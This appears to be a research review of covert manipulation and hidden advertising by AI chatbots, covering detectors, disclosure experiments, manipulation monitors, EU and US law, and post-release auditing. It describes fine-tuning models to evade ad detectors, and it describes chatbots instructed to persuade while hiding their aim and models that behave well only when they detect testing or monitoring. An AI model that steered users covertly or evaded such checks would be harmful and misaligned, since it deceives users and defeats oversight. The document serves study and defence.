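Results improved sharply once researchers could train on newer data. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) tests seven detectors, trained on replies from four AI search engines, on ads written in different styles. The ads were overt or covert and appealed to reason or emotion, and newer language models wrote some of them. The best detector, based on a small model called ModernBERT, judges each word in the context of the whole reply. It caught 99.8% of the ads written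 in the familiar style and at least 98.8% in every other test, with a false positive rate of about 0.2%.

| Detector | False positive rate | Share missed | Precision if 1% of replies are manipulative | Precision if 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, given the right category | 10% | 12% | 8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.4, given only general signs | 10% | 27% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Winner of the 2025 ad contest | 9% | 24% | 8% | 0.8% |
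| Runner-up in the 2025 ad contest | 0.4% | 53% | 57% | 12% |
| ModernBERT ad detector, worst result | 0.2% | 1.2% | About 80% | About 30% |

The last row is the most encouraging evidence that automated detection can work, but much of the improvement comes from testing on data similar to the training data. MiniLM, a smaller model, had an F1 score of 0.58 in the 2025 contest after training on the older dataset. It scored 0.957 in the 2026 study, after training on the newer dataset and being tested on a different sample of the same kind of replies. The 2026 tests also varied only the ads and used the same 4,316 ad-free replies each time. Those replies came from the search engines that had supplied the training data, so the false positive rate could be higher on another company's chatbot.

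The other detectors were easier to evade. When newer models wrote covert ads that appealed to reason, the share that MiniLM caught fell from 94% to 63%. For a random forest, a much simpler classifier that could run on an ordinary phone, the share fell from 91% to 43%. Combining detectors may not solve this, because similar ones tended to miss the same ads. Of the ads that MiniLM or a closely related model missed, both missed 45% on average.

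### Advertisers that train against the detector

An advertiser can also use a detector to practise evading it. In the other half of the 2025 contest, teams wrote ads meant to get past the organisers' classifier. A simple baseline, which added a stock sentence recommending the product, escaped detection 0.4% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the best entry, from Dutta and colleagues.

The method took little compute. A small open model wrote several versions of each reply, and a second copy of the model scored how obvious the advertising was. The team then trained the first copy to write more like the least obvious version, in only 30 training steps. The classifier it had to evade wasn't used in this training, so the ads had become harder to spot in general. An operator could repeat the training whenever a new detector came out. A detector that anyone can download helps independent auditors,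 but it also lets advertisers test whether their ads would be caught.

In the 2026 study, language models inserted each ad into a finished reply, which left a separate passage for the detector to find. Even then, ModernBERT was much better at detecting that a reply contained an ad than at marking which words belonged to it. Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026* also has teams locate and remove the ad. In its example, a search engine recommends three cold brew coffee makers and then adds a paragraph praising a company's tea bottle. A reader could delete that paragraph and keep a useful answer. An operator could avoid adding a separate passage if the sponsor paid to promote one of the three coffee makers and the model described the other two a little less warmly.

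## Warnings and disclosures shown to users

A detector protects users only if someone tells them what it finds, and how well a warning works depends largely on its content. General warnings about a biased writing assistant did not protect writers, and "Sponsored" labels did little to change what shoppers chose. But in several experiments in 2026, some disclosures did weaken an AI's influence, in one case by more than three-quarters.

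### An AI label and a statement of intent

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has generally required that chatbot users be told they are talking to an AI. A chatbot's operator could also tell them that the AI is trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared giving only the first disclosure with giving both, using 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant discussed one of 60 policy proposals, four from each of 15 policy areas. The researchers chose proposals on which chatbots had been fairly persuasive in an earlier British experiment.

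All participants talked to the same chatbot for two to six rounds, and the survey presented the chat as outreach from a campaign. The chatbot was told to argue for the policy with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. One group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group saw a card with an "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, then a banner with the same message throughout the chat. For the third group, the card added the sentence "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". It also gave the position the chatbot would defend, quoted part of its prompt and mentioned the instruction to hide its aim.

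Before and after the chat, participants used sliders to rate their support for the policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. The average of the three answers gives an attitude score from 0 to 100.

| Group | Participants | Average shift towards the policy | Recall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 509 | 12.6 points | 29.5% wrongly remembered an AI label |
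| AI label | 494 | 13.1 points | 97.8% remembered the label |
| AI label and statement of intent | 497 | 6.3 points | 79.1% remembered the statement of intent |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of much more than two points in either direction. The statement of intent roughly halved the shift. If the statement affected only the people who remembered it, it reduced their shift by about 8.6 points.

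The label failed partly because it told people something they already knew. In every group, including the one without a label, at least 98% of people said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. But labels also seem to do little when it is less obvious who wrote the text. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested written policy messages, which moved readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost 95% of the participants who saw a label believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on persuasion.

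Readers have reason to suspect that an argument is one-sided if they know someone set a machine to persuade them, but no particular reason if they know only that a machine wrote it. Participants who saw the statement of intent reported looking for flaws and thinking of counterarguments more often, and 15.5% of them openly disagreed with the chatbot during the chat, compared with 7.1% of those who saw no disclosure. They were not significantly angrier, and they stayed in the conversation slightly longer.

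Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot tell which part of the card worked. Learning that a chatbot has been instructed to hide its aim may weaken its influence more than learning the aim. Some participants may also have reported a smaller change because they didn't want to look gullible, a possible problem in any experiment that warns people and then asks whether they changed their minds. The researchers expect the effect could weaken as people get used to such cards.

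### A warning that names no particular aim

Only someone who knew the chatbot's instructions could write the card. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning that anyone could write. It explained that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, people who read it before a political conversation changed their attitudes about half as much as people who did not. Some participants were also told which side their chatbot would argue for, but this made no significant difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI.

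"About half" may overstate the warning's effect, because it averages percentage reductions across topics, including some with very little persuasion to begin with. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the reductions in points instead, the warning removed about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The average shift without a warning was 8.4 points, so the warning seems to have removed closer to a quarter of it.

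Every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade, so the experiments didn't test whether people who had read the warning would also discount an honest chatbot. If manipulation is rare, people who see the warning in ordinary use would mostly be talking to honest chatbots.

### A watchdog that barks during the chat

A warning can also appear when a chatbot seems to be steering the user. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that shows an animated dog beside the conversation. A separate language model checks each exchange for five patterns: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in topics the user never raised, and harmful suggestions. If the model flags one, the dog barks, and the tool names the pattern and gives the user a question to think about.

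In one study, 150 Americans used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and research a presentation about social media. The chatbot had instructions to use one of the five patterns in ten of its 28 replies, and each of these ten led to a decision. In one case, it praised a hotel that was more expensive and had lower Google ratings than another nearby.

| Group (30 people each) | How often people followed the steered suggestions |
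|---|---|
| No tool | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the five patterns beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% |
| Warnings during the chat that the user could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings during the chat that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the group with dismissible warnings differed significantly from the group with no tool. With 30 people in each group, the experiment is too small to rank the four versions, so it does not show that requiring a reply made the warnings worse.

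The people who saw dismissible warnings were no more aware of manipulation afterwards. They rated its presence at 3.1 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.5 for the group with no tool, but the difference was not significant. They also did not flag significantly more of the manipulative messages. Across all five groups, 80% of participants never flagged one. Someone who has just seen a warning has little reason to flag the same message, but this doesn't explain the low ratings from people who had seen about 13 warnings on average. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that a brief warning may change behaviour without much conscious thought, though they did not measure this.

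Constant interruptions might also have made people more likely to reject anything the chatbot proposed. Most of the decisions were a choice between accepting and declining a suggestion, and the measure covered only those where the chatbot was steering people, so a person who declined everything would have looked well protected. The hotel decision is better evidence that the warnings improved people's judgement, because it required a choice between two named options. Half of the group with no tool picked the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those with dismissible warnings.

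### Labels on each manipulative reply

Smith and colleagues built DISARM, an interface that shows users what a chatbot may be trying to achieve and how it is pressuring them. They tested it on 488 people in the United States, who each chose a topic and asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a hidden and harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. They adapted the experiment from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an earlier study of belief change, and used the topics that had produced the largest changes in belief.

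The 238 people with DISARM saw a warning after the chatbot's third reply that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and described the hidden incentive it might serve. Users could also open a summary of the conversation. An earlier prototype kept a detailed panel permanently on screen, but the 12 people who tried it found the panel overwhelming and rarely used it.

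Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how true they thought a statement was, while the chatbot tried to increase their agreement with it. Ratings rose by an average of 15.3 points among people without DISARM and 3.3 points among people with it, a 78% smaller increase. People with DISARM also rated the chatbot as less ethical and less reliable. Their intention to act on its advice fell less than their opinion of it did.

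Only 4.6% of the users' messages challenged the chatbot's motives, while 40.5% continued the conversation without any resistance. Users who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim, but they may have been easier to persuade from the start.

The tags were accurate because DISARM had information a real detector would not have. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan naming the tactic it would use, and the interface took its tags from that plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of the researchers agreed only moderately on 100 replies, and an AI classifier agreed with them little more often than chance. The 78% is therefore an estimate of what accurate disclosure could achieve, not of what a detector can do now.

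It is also unclear how much the tags contributed, because no group saw only the opening notice. The results for general warnings suggest that the notice alone could account for a good part of the effect.

### Why some disclosures work and others fail

Even telling people outright that an AI is trying to persuade them does not always make it less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI argue people out of conspiracy theories they believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale without a warning, and by 9.1 points when the researchers told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more.

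| What users learned | When | Who could provide it | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is an AI | Before and during | The operator | No meaningful change | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
| Which products have sponsors | Before and during | The operator | Sponsored choices 61% to 56%, not significant | Salvi and colleagues |
| The writing assistant is biased | Before or after | The operator, or anyone who has tested it | No reduction | Williams-Ceci and colleagues |
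| AI can be made to persuade and may be one-sided | Before | Anyone | Attitude change down by about half | Orchinik and Rand |
| The AI will dispute a conspiracy theory | Before | The operator | 10.9 points to 9.1, not significant | Costello and colleagues |
| The chatbot's aim and instructions | Before and during | The operator | 12.6 points to 6.3 | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
| This reply may be manipulative | During | An independent detector | Compliance 72% to 54% | Poonsiriwong and colleagues |
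| The tactic and hidden aim behind this reply | During | Someone who knows the chatbot's plan | 15.3 points to 3.3 | Smith and colleagues |

The experiments measured different things on different subjects, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable. Still, nearly all the disclosures that worked alerted people to a motive or a possible slant, and the identity label did neither.

Sponsorship labels also reveal a motive, so something else must explain why they failed. A warning may help only when the user has information or opinions to weigh against the AI's argument. Someone discussing housing policy usually has views and can think of objections. Visitors to Paris could look up both hotels' ratings and prices. But a reader choosing between novels she has never read learns from a label that the seller has an interest in her choice, not which novel she would prefer. The warnings about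 autocomplete also didn't give writers the missing arguments.

This explanation fits the conspiracy theories less well, since believers presumably had plenty of objections ready. The facts probably matter more in that case. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Strong evidence against a false claim is still strong when it comes from someone with an agenda. Policy questions, by contrast, usually have good arguments on both sides, so a selection of true facts can mislead. If that is right, a statement of intent could weaken one-sided advocacy while leaving a sound correction largely intact. That would be a good reason to prefer it to a warning that made people doubt everything.

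There is less evidence about when to warn users. In the AI Watchdog experiment, briefings before the chat and warnings during it did not differ reliably in their effects. DISARM offers some evidence that telling people afterwards is less effective. Everyone in that study learned of the chatbot's hidden aim at the end, but people who had chatted without DISARM still rated the chatbot's advice as more accurate and were more inclined to follow it.

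None of these experiments tested whether people respond differently to a disclosure when it comes from an operator rather than an independent body. Researchers wrote every disclosure and had no reason to make it weak. An operator that dislikes a warning can make it short, pale and easy to dismiss.

### Who would tell the user

A manipulator will not voluntarily disclose its hidden aim. Even an operator with an honest cause has reasons not to disclose its aim, because disclosure reduced the campaign's persuasive effect by about half in the British experiment. Participants who saw the statement of intent also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. Such disclosure therefore needs either a law requiring it or a detector that does not depend on the operator.

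Since a company can report a false or incomplete purpose, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. Even then, operators could disclose only the aims they know about, not a preference that another company has secretly planted in an assistant's memory or a change that an intruder has made to the model. An independent monitor could in principle detect some of these cases, as well as operators that lie, but it would bring its own risks.

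### What could go wrong with a monitor

The error rates of existing detectors suggest that false alarms are the most immediate problem. The model behind AI Watchdog agreed with the researchers' script on 92% of replies when the researchers selected it, but on only about 80% during the experiment. People with dismissible warnings saw about four false alarms in the 18 replies that were meant to be clean. At that rate, a user would get a warning every four or five replies in a conversation without manipulation. Users might learn to ignore the warnings or come to distrust good advice.

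A monitor can also reassure people too much. Smith and colleagues warn of a "protective honeypot", an interface that points out manipulation but implies that it is safe to keep talking. They suggest that the tool should help users leave a chatbot that keeps manipulating them, perhaps for another assistant or a source that isn't AI.

The AI Watchdog monitor changed people's decisions without making them measurably more aware of manipulation, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that someone with other motives could use the same mechanism to steer people. A retailer's monitor, for example, might warn users more often when a chatbot recommends a rival shop. The researchers therefore consider independent auditing of the monitor a minimum requirement. An auditor could test for such favouritism by giving the monitor replies that are identical except for swapped company names.

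A monitor has to read every message to detect manipulation, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of people called their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. A company that collected monitoring data at scale could also use it to identify who is easiest to influence. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the steered suggestions and reported less manipulation.

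Browser extensions have already abused this kind of access. Koi, a security company, found eight extension listings from one publisher that harvested people's conversations with AI chatbots. Together they had more than 8 million users, and they included an ad blocker and a security tool called Urban Browser Guard. Most carried a "Featured" badge from the browser's extension store. According to The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025), the publisher's main product, a VPN, began collecting conversations by default after an update in July 2025, so people who installed and checked it before then would not have detected this.

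Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that a monitor must run on the user's own device, so that no other company receives the conversations. Their prototype instead sent each exchange to a model on the researchers' server, partly because many participants' computers could not have run the model. They chose an open-weight model so that others could later replace it with a smaller one, though the smaller model may be less accurate. The model they chose raised five false alarms in 90 replies, while the worst of the nine open-weight models they compared raised 54.

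A monitor that runs on the user's device can still send data elsewhere, as the harvesting extensions did from people's own browsers. An auditor would have to check what the monitor sends out, both at first and after every update.

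## Legal bans and disclosure duties in Europe and the United States

The European Union has banned some manipulative AI since 2 February 2025 and has required chatbots to identify themselves as AI since 2 August 2026. The United States has no general ban and relies instead on older consumer law and a few state laws about particular kinds of chatbot.

### The four conditions of the European ban

The ban is in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its wording is abstract, so much depends on how authorities interpret it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) explain each part with examples. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could read the law differently (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*).

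A practice is illegal only if it meets four conditions:

- Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision that those people would not otherwise have made.
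- That decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The first condition covers both the company that supplies a system (the provider) and a business that uses it (the deployer). A chatbot's operator may be either or both. The European Commission expects the provider of a general-purpose chatbot to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation and to forbid manipulation in the terms of use. Open-source systems are not exempt.

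Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, for example through images that flash by too quickly to notice. Hidden steering in a chatbot usually involves text that the user can read, so manipulative and deceptive techniques matter more here. The Act does not define either term. The Commission interprets manipulative techniques as those designed to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, often by exploiting cognitive biases, and deceptive techniques as those that present false or misleading information.

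The Commission holds that a technique can be "purposefully" manipulative even if no one intended it to be. Citing Carroll and colleagues, it accepts that a system may learn manipulation from its training data. It exempts incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions, and may exempt false statements that a model makes by mistake. Its examples of deception include a system that recognises a test and behaves well until the test ends. Auditors fear the same behaviour from a model with a secret loyalty.

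An effect is enough to meet the third condition, even if nobody intended it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, lawmakers added this rule during drafting. They also added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the original proposal, which had mentioned only subliminal ones.

The Commission defines an informed decision as one made with knowledge of the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI might affect one's behaviour. Someone who does not know that a sponsor influenced a recommendation lacks part of that knowledge. It is harder to show that the impairment was "appreciable", meaning substantial. Authorities normally consider an average member of the affected group, but can consider a particular person if the system tailored its manipulation to individuals.

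They only need to show that the technique was likely to change behaviour, and they can use scientific evidence to show it. The e-book experiment could support such a case, because instructions to persuade raised sponsored choices by 34 percentage points. The one-point shift after eight weeks of stealth persuasion is probably too small to support one.

Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and the Commission weighs its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and the victims' vulnerability. Harm to many people counts for more, but the effect on each person must still be significant. An operator that cheated ten million people out of €2 each, or €20 million in total, might therefore not break the ban.

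The guidelines treat damage to society mainly as something that can accompany harm to individuals, so the ban is poorly suited to political slant. Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, a study of the Act and disinformation, calls the term "significant harm" ambiguous. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly, because breaking them carries the Act's highest fines.

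### Three cases under the ban

The marketers behind the memory links do not supply the assistant, and they probably do not "use" it in the Act's sense, since the visitor's click runs the prompt. Even if the ban covered them, Microsoft did not show that the links changed anyone's decisions, let alone caused significant harm.

A shop that used the e-book chatbot with concealed persuasion would probably meet the first three conditions, and its system prompt would prove its objective. The case would fail the harm condition, because customers would lose a few dollars on a book they might still enjoy.

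xAI admitted that someone had directed Grok to give a particular political response, without saying who or why. The ban does not require proof of intent, but a regulator would have to show that the replies impaired people's decisions and were likely to cause significant harm. Neither would be easy to show, because users quickly recognised the replies as strange.

The ban better fits the payday lenders in the tests by Maier and colleagues, because a chatbot that steers people in financial distress towards expensive loans could plausibly cause each of them significant financial harm. A companion ban, Article 5(1)(b), also covers harmful exploitation of a person's age, disability or social and economic situation.

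### Who enforces the ban and what they can demand

Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, divides investigations between the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office is responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. That should include ChatGPT and Grok. National authorities handle most other systems, such as a small shop's chatbot that runs on another company's model.

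Anyone can complain to the authorities about a suspected breach. If only the AI Office may investigate a company, a national authority can ask it to do so, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act.

The AI Office can demand documents and data, enter a company's premises, copy its records and question its staff. It can order the company to explain its AI system and give investigators access to it, and can appoint independent experts to help. It can also order companies to keep relevant data, which would have helped in the Grok case, where many of the replies were soon deleted. Companies that refuse to cooperate risk penalties of up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. Under EU product-safety law, authorities can also obtain products under a cover identity, so an investigator could test a chatbot while posing as an ordinary user.

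Sources differ on when the ban became enforceable. The Future of Privacy Forum gives 2 August 2025, while the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) states that the enforcement rules apply only from 2 August 2026. Both dates have a basis in the Act because its rules on penalties took effect a year before its rules on investigations.

Authorities have had little time to test the ban. A year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced enforcement. In May 2026, the European Commission reported that member states were still designating authorities they should have named by August 2025. Member states had told the Commission a year earlier, in a consultation on the ban, that they lacked practical experience with it. An investigation opened when authorities gained their full powers in August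 2026 would have been only four months old in early December.

### What Article 50 makes companies disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act requires disclosure whether or not anyone suffers harm. It creates four main duties:

| Duty | Who has to comply |
|---|---|
| Tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious | The provider |
| Put a machine-readable mark in AI-generated text, images, audio and video | The provider |
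| Tell people when a system infers their emotions or categorises them from biometric data | The deployer |
| Label deepfakes and certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest | The deployer |

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Union gave systems already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay does not cover the other duties. *Digital omnibus on AI*, by the law firm COBALT, mentions Commission guidelines and a voluntary code on marking to help companies comply. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

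Publishers do not have to label a text on a matter of public interest if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Providers do not have to mark the output of tools that only assist with standard editing, which may exempt some autocomplete.

None of these duties requires an operator to disclose a sponsor, a political instruction or its system prompt. The European Commission expects labels on chatbots and deepfakes to reduce deception and its harmful effects on people's opinions. This expectation is reasonable when the deception is about who is speaking, as when a scammer's chatbot imitates a relative. It is less convincing when the user already knows she is talking to an AI, because labelling the chatbot in the British experiment did not make it less persuasive. The Commission accepts that some people may be manipulated despite a notice, and that Article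 5 could still apply then.

### Manipulation in the code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts finished in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must assess in their most capable models. The other three are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The manipulation category covers models that could help someone strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. The code emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

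Companies that sign the code agree to evaluate the risk of manipulation, reduce it where necessary and report the results to the AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on manipulation, and Meta refused to sign.

The code is better suited to judging what a model could do than what a particular operator does with it. A retailer could instruct a model that has passed the assessment to favour a sponsor. The code also has limited legal force. The European Union says that following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act, although companies can use a code that the Commission considers adequate to help demonstrate compliance. But a signatory's reports to the AI Office include the system prompt, which investigators could compare with what they find later.

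### What consumer law adds

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a consumer law from 2005, often fits hidden advertising better because it does not require significant harm. According to the European Commission, an authority only has to show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's purchasing decision. Even accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a way that distorts that decision. That rule would help in a case like the e-book chatbot, which rarely made things up but disparaged the alternatives.

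The directive also bans some practices outright. A business may not pay for promotion in editorial content without making this clear, or hide payments for a higher place in search results. Both rules predate AI chatbots, so a court would have to decide whether a chatbot's recommendation counts as editorial content or a search result. If it counts as neither, an authority could still argue that the business concealed its commercial intent.

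The memory links fit this law better than they fit the AI ban. A website that sells something is a business dealing with consumers, and an authority could call the button's label misleading. The authority would still have to argue that the label was likely to affect what people bought.

Consumer law does not normally cover political persuasion, because nobody is selling anything. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, covers some of it. The Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the risks that their services, including their algorithms, create for society. It also restricts dark patterns, which are interface designs that manipulate users. The European Commission thinks existing law already covers the worst dark patterns, but plans to monitor them and AI companions.

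### Consumer law and chatbot laws in the United States

The nearest US equivalent is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It does not have to prove intent or significant harm. An undisclosed sponsor in a shopping chatbot would fit this test well. FTC staff warned in 2023 that people should know when an AI recommends something because of a commercial relationship.

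The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Instead, it obtains an order against the company and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Its authority covers commerce rather than political opinion, and the First Amendment would make it hard to ban a slant like Grok's.

A July 2025 executive order, the closest thing to a federal rule on political slant, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors can meet part of this requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. The order applies only to government purchases, so it doesn't protect people who use the same models at home.

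Utah's HB 452, in force since May 2025, regulates mental health chatbots. These chatbots may advertise a product in a conversation only if they clearly identify the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship. With narrow exceptions, the company also may not use what someone types to choose or target advertisements. This rule stops a company from using a person's account of her insomnia or divorce to decide what to sell her, which labeling the advertisement would not prevent. Companies can be fined up to $2,500 per violation.

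California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which offer users something like a social relationship. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is an AI. The operator must also have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law excludes customer service bots and does not require operators to disclose a chatbot's sponsor or political instructions.

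Congress has not passed a general law against manipulative AI. The GUARD Act, which senators introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to tell users that they are not human, but it would do little about chatbots' hidden aims.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. He also told the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI answers. The order cannot repeal a state law itself, but a court could block one if the Justice Department sues successfully.

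### Whether enforcement needs a reliable detector

Srivastav and colleagues argue that a ban on manipulative AI assumes that authorities can recognise manipulation, which current methods cannot do reliably. They blame the methods rather than the law, but they consider such bans unenforceable until regulators specify what reliable detection means in practice. Their tests support part of this argument, because no authority could fairly fine a company over a flag that is probably false.

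The opposing argument is that regulators can prove a case without classifying replies. They can obtain the sponsor's contract, the system prompt, staff emails and the company's sales data. The FTC relied heavily on internal documents in its case against Amazon, which it accused of enrolling people in Prime without their consent. It used the documents to argue that Amazon knew about the problem, and Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in September 2025 without admitting wrongdoing.

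The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to employees and others who report breaches, and the AI Office opened an online channel for them in November 2025.

Company records can help prove an effect as well as an aim. Many companies test a new feature by giving it to only some users, and the results might show how many more sponsored products those users bought. Investigators with access to the system could also ask it the same questions with and without the suspicious instruction, as the New York Times did with Grok's published prompts. They could then compare totals across all the replies without having to decide whether any single reply was manipulative.

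This answer is convincing when an operator wrote the instruction and kept records. It is weaker when a model has learned to manipulate by itself, because there may be no contract or email to find. Srivastav and colleagues have the stronger argument in such cases, since Article 5(1)(a) covers them without requiring intent. The company's files are also unlikely to explain changes that an intruder made to a model.

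Documents also help only after someone has decided where to look. The AI Office needs reasonable grounds for suspicion before it opens a formal investigation, although it can request information earlier. A complaint or a leak could provide those grounds, but users rarely notice subtle steering. Even a detector with many false alarms could help a regulator decide where to start.

Neither side's approach removes the need to prove significant harm. A sponsor's contract could show why a chatbot recommended a book, but the buyer would still have spent only a few dollars. Consumer law would be the obvious alternative, but the AI Office could not simply hand over the contract for a consumer case, because the European Union allows evidence collected with these powers to be used only for enforcing the AI Act.

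## Monitoring AI systems after release

Tests before release cannot rule out covert manipulation, because an operator can add a sponsor to the system prompt after the tests end. Monitoring means measuring a product repeatedly while people are using it. In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NIST AI 800-4, a survey of what makes monitoring difficult.

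### What NIST collected

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) surveys problems raised by practitioners and researchers, drawing on three online workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The paper reports more than 250 participants, although the attendance figures for the three workshops add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the comments and excerpts by theme.

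The document sets no requirements. It mainly contributes a list of unsolved problems, and its literature review stops in June 2025, before ChatGPT carried ads. The document divides monitoring into six categories. None is specifically about manipulation, but a shopping assistant with a hidden sponsor could raise concerns in all six, as the examples in the last column show.

| Category | Question | Possible sign in a shopping assistant |
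|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Recommendations shift after an update |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Some servers run a different version of the model |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Customers follow paid advice without recognising it |
| Security | Can the system withstand attacks and misuse? | Outsiders plant preferences in its memory |
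| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Paid recommendations have no label |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Millions of people buy slightly worse products |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues see this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. Participants asked, for example, how to monitor "dark design patterns" such as flattery.

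### The obstacles that matter most for manipulation

Many of the obstacles on the list would slow down any kind of monitoring. Computing is expensive, qualified staff are scarce, and products change quickly. Several others are particularly serious when monitoring for covert manipulation.

One problem participants reported was that they had too few reliable reference answers to judge a system's output against. This is a bigger problem for advice than for arithmetic, because a question such as which novel to recommend has no single correct answer.

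Deception can also make monitoring unreliable. A model may behave well when it detects monitoring, and an operator could produce the same result by recognising an auditor's accounts and treating them honestly.

User feedback is also an unreliable way to detect manipulation. One participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, and users who don't know that someone is steering them may be content. For instance, most people who wrote with a slanted autocomplete called its suggestions balanced.

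Finally, some harms are spread across thousands of people and may be impossible to observe in any one of them. For example, if a chatbot moved support for a policy by one percentage point, only a comparison of many replies or many users could reveal it.

### How a repeated-query audit works

An outsider can test a product by asking it the same questions repeatedly and comparing the answers. Suppose a consumer group wants to know whether a popular assistant favours certain banks. It might write 50 questions about savings and fix their wording before seeing any answers, so that it cannot drift towards questions that produce suspicious replies. The questions should look like ordinary ones, or the provider may recognise the audit.

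The group then needs several user profiles. David Rand, a co-author of the experiments on general warnings, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI tends to mirror its users' biases. Two people can therefore get different answers without any manipulation. The group could create 20 accounts and vary one trait at a time, such as age or income, to learn which traits affect the answers.

Because replies vary by chance, the group asks each question many times from each account, starting a new conversation each time. With 50 questions, 20 profiles and 24 runs, it would collect 24,000 replies. It should save each reply with its date, settings and any sources, in case the company later changes the product.

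The last step is to repeat the audit every month and compare the results. This can reveal a sudden shift, and investigators can use its date to work out where to look in the company's records. But the results will show no shift if the assistant has favoured the bank since its launch.

The group could instead compare the assistant with a reference system. If developers can access the same model without the operator's instructions, a difference between the two would point to something the operator added. This comparison would miss a bias in the model's weights, because both versions would share it. Comparing the assistant with a rival company's model might expose that bias, but rival models also differ for innocent reasons.

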